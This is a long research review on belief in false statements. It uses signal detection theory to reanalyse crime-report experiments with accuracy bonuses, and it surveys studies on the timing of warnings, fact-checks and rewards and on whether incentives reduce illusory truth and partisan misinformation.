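Signal detection theory separately measures how well people tell true statements from false ones and how readily they answer "true". Applied to belief, it assumes that every statement produces some feeling of truth, which is stronger on average for true statements but varies a good deal. A person answers "true" whenever the feeling exceeds a threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example from the courtroom. How a judge defines reasonable doubt affects how willing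 jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

The calculation needs two numbers. H is the share of true statements that a person calls true, and F is the share of false statements that the person calls true. The function z turns each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

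- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell true from false at all. A negative c means the person leans towards answering "true", and a positive c means they lean towards "false".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone calls 80% of true statements true, but also 40% of false ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, d′ is about 1.1 and c is about −0.3. The table shows two ways this person might come to believe fewer false statements. Memory bias is defined as before, but this test has only two answers.

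| Illustrative case | H | F | d′ | c | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 20 points |
| Only the threshold moves | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 points |
| Sensitivity improves | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 5 points |

Moving the threshold to zero stops a person from believing 11 false statements in every hundred, but also from believing nine true ones. Better sensitivity removes 15 false beliefs without removing any true ones. Yet the memory bias disappears entirely only in the first case. A memory bias of zero is therefore no evidence that people have become better at telling true from false. Testing for that improvement requires looking at the two error rates separately.

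*Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* gives a similar warning about another common score, the difference between people's average ratings of true and false items. If people use the rating scale differently, that score can change in a way that looks like better judgement. The paper recommends signal detection measures instead, such as the area under the curve that plots H against F for every possible threshold.

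These formulas also rest on the assumptions that feelings of truth follow normal curves and that the curves have the same spread for true and false statements. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot check this with a two-answer test. They would need graded answers, such as confidence ratings. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, also distinguish a third influence on judgements of truth, the tendency to accept claims that agree with one's own views. This is probably a small influence in the crime-report task, since participants have no prior opinion of the two fictitious robbers.

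### Did the bonus raise the threshold for belief?

Pantazi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that high stakes change people's threshold for belief. They reasoned that deeper processing should have improved memory for all statements, whereas the bonus seemed to affect memory only for the false ones. But in signal detection terms, an effect limited to false statements is evidence against a general change of threshold, because a higher threshold should also have made people accept fewer true statements.

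If the early-judgement bonus had only raised the threshold for belief, the group offered it should also have called fewer true statements true, by about 13 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the group without a bonus called 69% of the true statements true, which was the average across all four groups in the second experiment. That group called 30% of the false statements true, so its d′ would be about 1.0. Raising the threshold enough to lower the 30% to the 19% of the early-judgement-bonus group would then lower the 69% to about 56%. The experiment easily detected the 11-point fall for false statements, so it should have detected a 13-point fall for true ones, but Pantazi and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups in any kind of answer to true statements.

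This estimate is rough because the test allowed three answers and the formula is made for two. A smaller change in threshold is also possible. But the early-judgement-bonus group mistook only slightly more true statements for false (about 4 points). Even if that rise came entirely out of correct answers, d′ would still have risen from about 1.0 to 1.3.

Pantazi and colleagues report neither d′ nor c, and they may have meant "threshold" in a looser sense. A listener could apply a stricter standard only to the voice known to be unreliable and leave the standard for true statements unchanged. But that listener would be using the voice as a label to tell false statements from true ones, and so would score higher on sensitivity. The claim is reasonable in that sense, though it no longer describes a general reluctance to believe.

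### Where the "true" answers went

d′ can rise because people recognise more false statements as false, or because they no longer remember hearing some of them and so stop calling them true. Such forgetting seems to have been common in the second experiment. People with the early judgement bonus answered "true" to false statements about 11 percentage points less often than people without a bonus, and "new" about 9 points more often. Since the only other answer was "false", correct answers rose by only about 2 points. With the memory bonus, "true" answers to false statements fell by about 6 points and "new" answers rose by 5 or 6, so there was almost no gain in correct answers.

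These figures come from the midpoints of the published intervals, and the 9-point rise could be anything from 4 to 14. Still, they fit poorly with the idea that the bonus mainly helped people store the "false" label, because that should have produced many more "false" answers. They fit better with the idea that people ignored the unreliable speaker. The speaker's voice reveals the label from the first word, so people can stop listening almost at once.

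The laboratory experiment doesn't show the same pattern. The share of false statements called new differed by only about 2 points between the groups, which could easily be chance. But the bonus's effect on memory was doubtful there, so there was little to explain. There were also few false statements, and a listener may gain less by ignoring a speaker who says seven sentences than one who tells half the story. Still, the laboratory bonus reduced the severity gap about as much as the online one did, which is a reason to doubt that people succeeded only by ignoring the speaker.

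The memory-bonus group's results are hard to explain this way as well. Ignoring one speaker would have cost these people money, yet they too called more false statements "new". They may have heard the statements, rejected them and then forgotten them because they didn't belong in the story. Or they may have become more willing to answer "new" whenever a statement felt unfamiliar.

Answers to the new statements help to test that last possibility. The table gives the percentages for the online experiment.

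| Group | Called new (correct) | Called true | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 66% | 10% | 24% |
| Early judgement bonus | 70% | 6% | 24% |
| Late judgement bonus | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| Memory bonus (early) | 73% | 7% | 19% |

Both early bonuses made people better at recognising new statements as new. This could reflect a clearer memory of the reports or a greater readiness to say "new". Greater readiness should also have led people to call more true statements new, but the researchers found no significant increase. In the laboratory, the bonus had no detectable effect on answers to new statements, but participants there called only 4% of them true, which left little room for a decrease.

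Pantazi and colleagues argue that the bonus did not simply discourage people from answering "true", because the memory-bonus group also called fewer new statements false. They acknowledge that this argument covers only that group. People with the early judgement bonus, whose memory bias fell the most, called fewer new statements true but no fewer false. The better evidence that they were not simply avoiding "true" is that their answers to true statements changed so little.

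### How much could guessing explain?

Guessing has to be separated from memory because it can produce what looks like a memory bias even when people remember both labels equally well. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019) explain in *More evidence against the Spinozan model* that raw error rates depend on whether people recognise the statement, whether they remember its label, and what they guess when they don't.

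Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate attention, memory and the threshold for belief. They showed 208 people 60 claims about invented brands, such as a jam said to contain no additives. A green badge marked a claim as true, a red badge marked it as false, and 12 claims had no badge. Half the people saw 36 green badges and 12 red, and the rest saw 12 green and 36 red. Afterwards, people said whether they had seen each claim and, if they said yes, which badge it had carried.

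The model treats each answer as the result of a series of steps. A person has some probability of recognising an old claim and, if they recognise it, some probability of remembering its badge. Anyone who fails at a step guesses. Estimated memory for the badges was between 57% and 66% in all cases and did not differ significantly between true and false claims. Guesses, however, varied with the badges people had seen. When guessing between the two badges, people who had seen mostly green ones chose "true" about 70% of the time, compared with about 27% for those who had seen mostly red ones.

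A tendency to guess "true" could produce similar results even if people remembered both labels equally well. Suppose that people recognise every statement, remember 60% of the labels for both true and false statements, and otherwise guess "true" 70% of the time. They will call 28% of false statements true (0.4 × 0.7) and 12% of true statements false (0.4 × 0.3). The memory bias is 16 points, the same as in the online group without a bonus. If a bonus then made them guess "true" and "false" equally often, both errors would be 20% and the bias would vanish. The actual figures with the early judgement bonus, about 19% and 18%, are close to this.

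Two results count against guessing as the main explanation. If people had only switched some guesses from "true" to "false", they would have correctly identified more false statements (8 points more in the example), but most of the actual shift was to "new" answers. Guessing in the memory test also cannot explain the smaller severity gap. Part of the apparent effect on memory could still be guessing, and fitting a suitable version of this model to the public data from 2024 would give a better estimate of how much.

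Nadarevic and Bell's participants could tell claims with a green badge from unchecked ones. Under the Spinozan model they should not have been able to, because memory would hold only "false" labels. But the claims were separate sentences, and even in the crime-report experiments the truth bias largely disappears with separate sentences, so the finding may not apply to a continuous story.

### Effort and motivation

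The evidence that money makes people try harder on everything is mixed. Online, memory improved for new statements but not for true ones, even though nearly a third of answers to the true statements were wrong, which left room for improvement. General effort is also unlikely to reduce the bias, because distraction in the 2018 experiments harmed memory without increasing the bias.

Pantazi and colleagues found no sign that people with a bonus responded more slowly in the laboratory, and no significant difference in total completion time online (p = 0.221). These times are a poor measure of effort during listening, because the recordings lasted equally long for everyone. They are better evidence that the bonus did not work by making people deliberate longer over their answers.

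After the online tasks, participants rated how much effort they had put into proposing a fair prison term and into distinguishing true from false information. For the prison term, average ratings were 9.6 with the early judgement bonus, 9.3 with the late one, 8.9 with the memory bonus and 8.5 with none. Ratings were clearly higher with the early judgement bonus than with no bonus. The published interval for the difference is 0.5 to 1.8 points, though the accompanying p-value of 0.15 is inconsistent with it and is probably a misprint. The late group did not differ significantly from the early one. People with a late bonus apparently tried about as hard to be fair as those with an early one, but their effort did not help.

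The effort people reported putting into distinguishing true from false did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.320), even though some were paid to remember the difference. People who reported more of this effort tended to have a smaller memory bias (r = −0.35) and a slightly smaller severity gap (r = −0.12). The bonus did raise effort to be fair, but that effort predicted neither the memory bias nor the severity gap.

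This makes it hard to argue that the bonus worked through effort that people noticed making. But the ratings are weak evidence, because participants gave them after the memory test, and those who found the test easy may have concluded that they had listened carefully. Participants who ignored the unreliable speaker also may not have described that as effort to distinguish true from false.

### Why a late bonus might fail

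A late bonus could fail because people never stored the "false" label. It could also fail because they remember the label, but the statement has already shaped their impression of the robber. A listener who hears that he was violent may immediately begin to see him as dangerous. When the money is offered several minutes later, the listener has an overall impression but no record of how much each sentence contributed to it. Even a listener who recalls that the violence was false would not know how far to correct that impression.

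Missing labels cannot fully explain the severity gap. Across the four groups, participants correctly identified 54% of the false statements. People with a late bonus could have used the labels they did remember to moderate their sentences, but their severity gap was no smaller than that of people without a bonus. Forgetting which speaker was unreliable is also an unlikely cause, at least in the original version of the task. Before the memory test, Pantazi and colleagues (2018) reminded participants which speaker was unreliable, and the bias still appeared.

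An experiment published in 1996 by Klaus Fiedler and others supports the idea of a lasting impression. They asked participants whether a particular person was aggressive. Those who answered no still tended to rate the person as more aggressive later.

As in the earlier experiments, memory errors and harsh judgements were only loosely correlated, at 0.24 in the laboratory and 0.44 online. Judgements may even influence memory, because someone who has come to see a robber as dangerous might infer that the report of violence must have been true. Pantazi and colleagues leave this possibility open.

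A further experiment could give people with a late bonus a list of the false statements before they judge. The list should remove most of the bias if the bias arises because people don't know which statements were false, but much of it should remain if the false content has already shaped their impression.

### Why ignoring the speaker would leave the Spinozan model standing

The Spinozan theory in *You can't not believe everything you read* applies only to statements that people understand. A listener who stops listening when the unreliable speaker begins may hear sounds or isolated words without working out what the sentence means, so the theory does not predict that the listener will believe it. If money reduced belief in false statements this way, the result would not show whether the listener could have understood them without believing them.

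To challenge the Spinozan model, researchers would have to show that people offered a bonus understood the false statements without believing them, even briefly. They could give the label only after each statement, as in the Hopi experiment, so that participants could not ignore the speaker, and check comprehension with questions about what the unreliable speaker had said. A smaller bias in a later memory test would not be enough, because a Spinozan listener could believe a statement for an instant and immediately reject it. The experiment would also need to measure belief during listening, with and without a bonus, using a task such as the word-recognition task that Hasson and colleagues used.

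## Do warnings, corrections and rewards for remembering also depend on timing?

In the crime-report task, a bonus reduced truth bias only when people learned of it before listening. That finding comes from one experiment, but warnings about falsehood and rewards for remembering mostly follow the same pattern, tending to work better before people meet the material than afterwards. Fact-checks can show the opposite pattern. In a large study of news headlines, "true" and "false" tags had the most effect a week later if people had seen them just after each headline. The most likely reason is that a late fact-check gives people information they lack, whereas a late bonus gives them only a motive to be right.

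### Warnings that some claims are false

In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) tested whether a warning weakens the illusory truth effect. They used trivia claims that about half of people believe, such as the claim that walruses use their tusks mainly for mating. Participants read 36 claims, half of them false, for five seconds each. They later rated those claims and 36 new ones on a six-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false".

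The warning said that half of the claims were true and half were false. In the first experiment, one group read it before seeing the claims and the other never read it. Both groups took the test three to six days later. In the other two experiments, the test came after 20 minutes. Some participants in these experiments read the warning only right before the test, while those who had read it before seeing the claims read it again before the test.

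| Experiment | Warning | New claims rated true | Repeated claims rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (220 students) | None | 51% | 70% |
| | Before reading | 51% | 60% |
| 2 (282 online workers) | None | 48% | 78% |
| | Before test only | 46% | 80% |
| | Before reading and before test | 53% | 65% |
| 3 (404 online workers) | Before test only | 49% | 76% |
| | Before reading and before test | 50% | 61% |

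In all three experiments, the early warning cut the gap between repeated and new claims by more than half. The late warning had no detectable effect. In the third experiment, telling some participants that "some" rather than "half" of the claims were false made no difference.

Warnings follow the same timing pattern as bonuses, but their benefit differs. Warned participants became less willing to believe repeated claims, whether true or false, and did not consistently get better at telling them apart. In the online bonus experiment, people with an early bonus accepted fewer false statements and about as many true ones. They could use the speaker's voice to tell which were which. Readers of unlabelled trivia had no such cue, so the warning could only make them more suspicious of every claim.

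The failure of the late warning is also less informative than it seems. Jalbert and colleagues point out that people rating a claim as true or false already know it might be false, so a warning at that stage adds little. They also cite a 2017 study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg, in which a general warning before the test did not help, but explaining the illusory truth effect in detail and telling people how to prevent it did. People can apparently correct for repetition even just before the test if they learn how it affects their judgment.

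Jalbert and colleagues suggest that the early warning works by suspending the usual assumption that speakers are truthful, so that readers think of alternatives as they read. Someone who reads that a triathlon starts with cycling may wonder whether it starts with swimming, and then think of swimming again at the test. This explanation fits the earlier finding that distrust brings the opposite of a message to mind, but none of the three experiments measured what people thought of while reading.

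They considered a simpler explanation, that warned participants remembered seeing a claim on an unreliable list and marked it down for that reason. If so, the warning should have helped less after several days than after 20 minutes, because such memories fade. It helped by about the same proportion at both delays. But this comparison is between students in one experiment and online workers in two others, so it doesn't rule out the explanation.

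### Judging truth at first sight

Rating each claim for truth on first reading gives people a stronger reason to check it than a warning alone does. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) had some participants rate statements for truth and others rate them for interest. Everyone then rated the truth of those statements and new ones. All participants had been told at the start that some statements were false, so any benefit of rating truth was in addition to the effect of a warning.

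In the first experiment, with 103 online workers, the false statements contradicted well-known facts, such as the cheetah being the fastest land animal. People who had first rated how interesting statements were gave repeated falsehoods an average of 2.85 on a six-point truth scale and new ones 2.69. Among people who had first rated how true statements were, the averages were 2.69 for repeated falsehoods and 2.74 for new ones, so repetition no longer made falsehoods seem truer.

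The other three experiments added facts that few people know, such as who the twenty-first US president was. In the third and fourth, participants also took a quiz at the end, so the researchers could separate the facts each person knew from those they didn't. The table shows average truth ratings of false statements in the third experiment, which had 68 students.

| First task | Fact known? | Repeated falsehoods | New falsehoods |
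|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | Yes | 2.95 | 2.66 |
| Rate truth | Yes | 2.32 | 2.44 |
| Rate interest | No | 4.07 | 3.93 |
| Rate truth | No | 4.02 | 3.87 |

Rating truth early removed the illusion for known facts and left it intact for unknown ones. The fourth experiment found the same after two days. The second experiment, which used only rough estimates of what people knew, showed a similar pattern, but the difference between known and unknown facts was not significant.

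Everyone in these experiments judged truth at the test, so the people who first rated how interesting the statements were resemble a group given a late accuracy goal. Repetition still swayed their judgments, even though they knew that the leopard is not the fastest animal. This closely parallels the late bonus, which also gave people a reason to be accurate after the material was in memory.

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh found that effort at first reading helps only people who have something to check a claim against. People listening to the crime reports know nothing about the robbers, but they can use the unreliable speaker's voice to judge a claim, as people in the trivia task use their knowledge. An early bonus may work because it prompts listeners to use that cue while they can still hear it.

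### Rewards for remembering

Memory researchers have studied the timing of monetary rewards more directly than misinformation researchers have. They usually tell participants whether remembering a particular item will earn a large or small sum. According to a review by Knowlton and Castel (2022), people encode valuable information more effectively, partly through deliberate strategy and partly through automatic processes. A reward announced after encoding comes too late to improve encoding in either way.

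The study most similar to the bonus experiment used films of everyday episodes. *Modelling the Effect of Monetary Incentives on Recognition Memory* (da Silva-Castanheira, Lalla and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with 47 people each. Participants learned whether each film was worth 25 cents or one cent either when they watched it or when they answered questions about its details. They answered more accurately about the 25-cent films only if they had known the value while watching.

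To find out why, the researchers fitted a drift diffusion model to the answers and response times. In this model, people gather evidence at a speed called the drift rate and decide once the evidence reaches a boundary. More cautious people set the boundary further away and take longer, while people with better memory have a higher drift rate. The drift rate was higher for the 25-cent films only when people knew the value while watching, which suggests that they remembered those films better and were not just answering more carefully.

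Da Silva-Castanheira and colleagues describe the benefit as one of selectivity. Each participant saw both high-value and low-value films, so some of the advantage for high-value films may have come from neglecting the low-value ones. The crime-report results could be explained similarly if a bonus leads people to attend less to the unreliable speaker.

People may score higher on recognition tests because their memory is better or because they have become readier to claim that they remember something valuable. Three online experiments with about 200 people each distinguished between these effects. Participants studied pictures worth different rewards and returned a day later to pick them out from new ones. In one experiment, higher rewards both strengthened memory and changed how readily people answered "old". In another, which used cash rewards of up to £10 per picture instead of points,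 rewards changed only how readily people answered "old". The researchers' summary, *Memory for Rewards Guides Retrieval*, concludes that people remember what an item was worth and use this to decide how to respond.

That explanation is hard to apply to the crime reports, because the bonus there covered the whole task. No statement was worth more than another, so remembering what a statement was worth could not have helped anyone decide how to answer. An early bonus could still have changed how people guessed in general.

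Announcing a reward early is not always enough, either. Ding, Zhu and Yan (2022), in *Encoding tasks moderated the reward effect on brain activity during memory retrieval*, offered rewards during learning and found that they improved recognition of objects only when the learning task required deep processing. The reward did not affect accuracy when the task was shallower, such as judging size.

Some late rewards do help. In *Mutual Influence of Reward Anticipation and Emotion on Brain Activity*, a 2017 experiment with a fairly small sample of students, offering 0.20 yuan (about three US cents) per correct answer during the test improved recognition. In *Repeated extrinsic rewards following retrieval practice facilitate later memory*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe earlier findings on rewards at the test as mixed. They suggest that people respond to such offers with different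 strategies, such as searching their memory harder.

Their own four experiments, with 138 people in the analysis, ruled out strategy by making rewards unpredictable. Participants learned pairs of words and pictures, then practised recalling the picture from the word in two rounds. Coins appeared on the screen after half of the attempts. In the experiment where the same items earned coins in both rounds, participants later recognised 65% of the rewarded pictures and 58% of the practised but unrewarded ones. Items that earned coins in only one round showed no such advantage. The rewards came after learning but before the final test, and they followed an attempt to recall the item. The late bonus in the crime-report task involved no such practice.

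Rewards may even strengthen memories of earlier events that had nothing to do with money. *Reward retroactively enhances memory consolidation for related items* (Patil, Murty and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect for items related in meaning to the rewarded ones. But in the plan for a larger online test, Tarder-Stoll, Schlichting and Duncan call the evidence on earlier neutral events inconsistent and expect any benefit to depend on the delay before the memory test. The late-bonus group in the crime-report task judged the robbers straight away, which left little time for such a slow process.

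The memory research makes it more plausible that a bonus works mainly during encoding, but it does not show that late rewards never work. Some of the experiments above suggest that a late reward can help people search for something they have already stored.

### Fact-checks that work better afterwards

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) found that labels did not help most when people saw them before the claim. In two experiments with 2,683 people in total, participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media on a four-point scale. One group saw a "true" or "false" label just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it just after reading and rating the headline. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without labels.

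Compared with the control group, people who saw the tags after the headlines misclassified 25.3% fewer of them. Tags shown alongside the headlines reduced misclassification by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand increased it by 6.6% in the first experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the second.

Much of the advantage of late tags came from the true headlines. For false headlines, tags shown afterwards reduced belief by 0.12 points on the four-point scale and tags shown alongside reduced it by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. Tags shown beforehand did not significantly reduce belief in false headlines. So there is strong evidence that a "false" label should not come before the headline, but weaker evidence that it should come after the headline rather than with it.

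Brashier and colleagues attribute the result to feedback. People who rate a headline and then learn whether it is true are surprised if they were wrong, or pleased if an unsure guess was right, and this helps them remember the answer. Those who see the tag first have no such surprise, and may skip the headline and never store it in memory as false.

Skipping false information could help in the crime-report experiment but not in the headline experiment. Listeners who ignore the unreliable speaker take in less false content that could sway the sentence they give a few minutes later. Readers who skip a headline marked false see it again a week later without the tag, and have no memory of the tag to help them judge it.

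The word "after" also covers very different delays. The headline tags appeared within moments, while readers still had the headline and their own rating in mind. The late bonus in the crime-report task came after two complete reports with dozens of statements, so the tags were hardly late by comparison.

### A motive is not information

Still, the main difference is that a tag gives people information, while a bonus gives them only a reason to be accurate. To discount a false statement, a person needs such a reason and also needs to know which statement is false. A tag identifies a particular headline as false, so it can help even someone who had no idea of this a moment earlier. If a bonus is offered early, people can still get the information themselves by paying attention to the speaker's voice. If it comes after they have forgotten the label, they can no longer tell which statements are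 false, even if they want to be accurate.

General warnings fall between the two, because people learn from them that about half of the claims are false but not which ones. That information is useful before people read the claims but nearly useless once they are rating them. Nadarevic and Aßfalg's detailed explanation was more useful at that stage because it identified what was distorting people's judgement.

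This account explains the memory results in the crime-report task better than it explains the prison terms, because people with a late bonus showed no sign of using even the "false" labels they remembered. If the false details had already shaped their impression of the robber, a late label might also correct an overall judgement less than it corrects belief in a single headline, which is all the headline experiments measured. Those experiments also offered no bonus, so the contrast between motive and information depends on comparing different studies.

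Other research also finds that information given after a claim works but wears off. An experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) compared people who saw only false claims with people who saw the claims followed by fact-checks. In an immediate test, average belief was 3.88 without a fact-check and 1.92 with one. After a delay, it was 5.06 and 3.82, so the benefit shrank from about two points to just over one. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) followed readers for two weeks and found that the effect of warnings shown before false headlines also fades.

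### Research from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused more on what a correction contains than on when it arrives. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) reports two experiments in which belief in corrected headlines rose again over time but stayed below belief in uncorrected ones. The most lasting corrections stated and labeled both the false detail and the true one. One reason, according to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025), is that people prefer a complete but wrong account of an event to one with a gap in it, so a correction should explain what happened instead. The crime-report labels never did this, so a listener who discounted the robber's violence had nothing to put in its place. That may be part of why the false version survived.

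Reviews have not settled on the best time to intervene. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), concludes that corrections after exposure reduce but do not eliminate false beliefs, and work best when they give a detailed reason. *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration* (2026) describes preparation before exposure as reliable in the short term but dependent on later reinforcement. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) lists the best time to correct a claim as a question for further research.

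In the most relevant new experiments, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) compared a general warning with a specific correction (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*). Across two experiments, 1,223 people read an article. Most read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as the claim that tax cuts for corporations and high earners benefit everyone.

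In the first experiment, some participants read a passage before the article explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and invent facts. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on them. Others saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, that it can make mistakes, after the article. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on their trust or on the article's influence. In the second experiment, a specific correction after the article reduced its influence. The influence disappeared only when people received both the passage and the correction.

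The late results fit the distinction between motive and information, since the disclaimer gave only a reason for caution while the correction dealt with the article's content. The early result is a reason not to draw broad conclusions from the trivia experiments, because telling people beforehand that a source is unreliable does not always protect them, even when they come to trust it less. The article also argued for a policy, and agreement with a contested view on taxes is a less exact measure of false belief than a mistake about a triathlon. The first experiment had roughly 100 people in each group, so it could have missed a small benefit of the early passage.

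## Do bonuses help when nobody marks which claims are false?

Bonuses help a little when nobody marks which claims are false, and sometimes not at all. In the crime-report task, the speaker's voice marked every false statement. Most false claims come without such a signal, so people have to rely on what they know, what seems plausible or what they can look up. Researchers have paid people to judge trivia, news headlines, posts about science and possible liars, and the gains in accuracy ranged from nothing to about seven percentage points. A common explanation is that money makes people try harder, but effort only helps if they have a cue, some knowledge or a tool to use. This explanation fits the broad pattern fairly well but does badly in the few direct tests.

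### Repeated trivia

For *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) recruited 321 people on a university campus. Participants first read 60 trivia statements, each shown for 1.5 seconds. One false statement was that Adelaide is Australia's oldest city. They then judged those 60 statements and 60 new ones as true or false. Half of each set was false. Everyone received 4 euros. One group could earn up to 12 euros more, gaining 10 cents for each right answer and losing as much for each wrong one. A second group had half those stakes, and a third had no bonus.

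Participants showed the usual effect of repetition, calling 63% of the repeated statements true, compared with 51% of the new ones. The difference averaged 12.1 percentage points in the two bonus groups and 13.4 in the group without a bonus. Bonuses did not make people more accurate either. Participants answered 52.1% of the questions correctly with a 12-euro bonus, 51.3% with a 6-euro bonus and 52.5% with none. They did seem to care about the money, since those with a bonus took about 4.3 seconds per answer and those without took 3.8.

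The bonus may have reduced the repetition effect slightly more than the two averages suggest. In an unplanned test, the effect was smaller with a bonus than without, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.048). But the 1.3-point gap between the averages is too small to produce that result in a sample of this size. The printed test statistic corresponds to a gap of about 4 points, or roughly a quarter of the repetition effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach advise against giving the test much weight, and their Bayesian analysis favours no effect of the bonus by a factor of about six. The safest reading is that the bonus left most of the illusion in place.

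The payment rule also gave people almost no reason to resist repetition. Half of the repeated statements were true, so someone who answered "true" to everything familiar would be right as often as wrong. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers by 11.5 points for true statements, which earned people money, and by 13.6 points for false ones, which cost them money. These effects nearly cancel out. On these figures, a person in the 12-euro group who completely resisted the effect of repetition would have earned about 13 cents more. Resisting false statements mattered more in the crime-report task, because people had to discount them to reach a fair sentence.

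The timing of the offer is another problem. Before reading the statements, the bonus groups learned only that they could earn up to 12 or 6 euros in the judging phase and that an explanation would follow. They learned the payment rule after reading. The instructions had presented the reading phase as a study of memory, and 1.5 seconds is hardly enough time to question a claim. So participants had little reason or opportunity to check anything until later, even though they knew about the money. Speckmann and Unkelbach suggest that a fuller explanation before reading might have worked better. They also note that everyone knew beforehand that half of the statements would be false, a kind of warning that weakened the illusion in other experiments. The group without a bonus had the same warning, so it may already have had some of the benefit that an early bonus could bring.

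Brashier and Rand (2021), in *Illusory Truth Occurs Even with Incentives for Accuracy*, found the same in two online experiments with 1,188 people. Nieman Lab describes the procedure. Participants rated how interesting they found 16 statements, some of them false, such as one that put Angel Falls in Brazil (it is in Venezuela). They then judged these and 16 new statements as true or false. Half of the participants could win a dollar if their answer to one randomly chosen question was correct. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the offer with every question in case people had forgotten it. Repetition misled people with and without the bonus, and the reminders made no difference.

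Each right answer carried a one-in-32 chance of winning a dollar, worth about three cents, so the incentive was weak. It is also unclear whether participants heard of the bonus before they first read the statements, because Nieman Lab places the announcement at the start of the questionnaire in one passage and at the start of the true-or-false test in another. Neither this work nor Speckmann and Unkelbach's compared an early offer with a late one. They show that money doesn't undo the effect of repetition once people have read the statements, but not whether a clear early offer would prevent it.

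### Political headlines

Small payments improved judgements of political news in four experiments by Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), reported in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*. In total, 3,364 Americans judged 16 headlines, eight true and eight false. Half appealed to Democrats and half to Republicans. In the first experiment, some of the 462 participants could earn 50 cents for 13 correct answers or a dollar for 15. They averaged 11.0 correct answers, too few to be paid, compared with 10.4 for people without the offer.

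The gain came from the true headlines, mostly those that favored the other party. People accepted 38% of these headlines without a bonus and 52% with one. Each person saw four of them, so the increase amounts to about half a correct answer, which is nearly the whole improvement. When Rathje and colleagues combined the four experiments, they found that the bonus increased belief in all eight true headlines. It did not significantly reduce belief in any of the false ones, and it increased belief in one.

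In the crime-report task, by contrast, an early bonus mainly reduced belief in false statements. In the headline task, the bonus raised the average score but did not help people catch false headlines.

One reason could be that true headlines came with a recognisable source, such as a national newspaper, while false ones came from obscure websites. People who wanted to be right could then have trusted the known sources more. Rathje and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by removing the sources from some headlines. The bonus seemed to help a little less without them, but the difference was not significant, and the experiment was too small to establish whether the sources mattered.

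Another possibility is that unpaid people let party loyalty influence their answers, and money gave them a reason to stop. The second experiment offers some support for this. Participants offered money both for accuracy and for predicting which headlines their own party would like averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 11.0 for those offered money for accuracy only. In the fourth experiment, the researchers replaced the bonus with a short text about how much people value accuracy and a promise of feedback on participants' answers. Acceptance of unwelcome true headlines rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for a cash bonus. Money was therefore not essential to this part of the gain, although the text did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

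People offered a bonus may also have given the answers they thought fact-checkers would give, whatever they believed themselves. Rathje and colleagues think this is unlikely to fully explain the effect, because the unpaid text had a similar effect and few participants admitted to answering against their beliefs. However, people who expect feedback may also try to guess what the fact-checkers think.

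### Political claims that nobody has seen before

Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, pointed out that most earlier experiments used claims that had already circulated, so some participants may have known the truth but admitted it only when paid. To rule this out, the researchers took 20 little-known findings from academic journals, wrote a tweet-length summary of each, and reversed half of them. They measured partisan bias as the difference between how often people believed messages that suited their politics and how often they believed messages that didn't.

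In the first study, 350 people worked either for a flat fee or for a bonus that rose by 10 cents with each correct judgement and fell by 10 cents with each error. The bonus reduced partisan bias by 33.5%. In the second study, with 402 people, the researchers raised the amount to $1.50, and the bonus reduced bias by 21.6%. The results give no sign that a larger bonus works better. They also do not show that it works less well, because the two studies recruited from different websites and paid different basic fees. If the messages were evenly divided between welcome and unwelcome ones, the share of correct judgements rose from about 57% to 61% in the first study and from 56% to 59% in the second.

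Here the money did make people reject some falsehoods. Belief in false messages that suited people's politics fell from 52% to 42% in the first study and from 51% to 45% in the second. Belief in unwelcome true messages rose by about 6 percentage points in both. Rathje and colleagues found only the rise in belief in unwelcome truths. This may be because some of their false headlines were far-fetched, such as a story about a White House chef who quit because the president ate only fast food, and people already doubted them as much as they were going to. This explanation is a guess, since neither team compared the two kinds of material.

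In their third study, with 592 people, Stein and colleagues tested whether the remaining bias came from guessing, since people who have no idea whether a claim is true might side with their party. Answering "false" neither earned nor cost anything, while the payoffs for answering "true" varied. In one version, a right "true" earned 50 cents and a wrong one cost $1.50, so an unsure person did best to avoid answering "true". Even then, the bonus removed only 39% of the bias for true messages and 44% for false ones. Stein and colleagues concluded that many people sincerely believed the false claims, in which case paying them to be honest would not help much.

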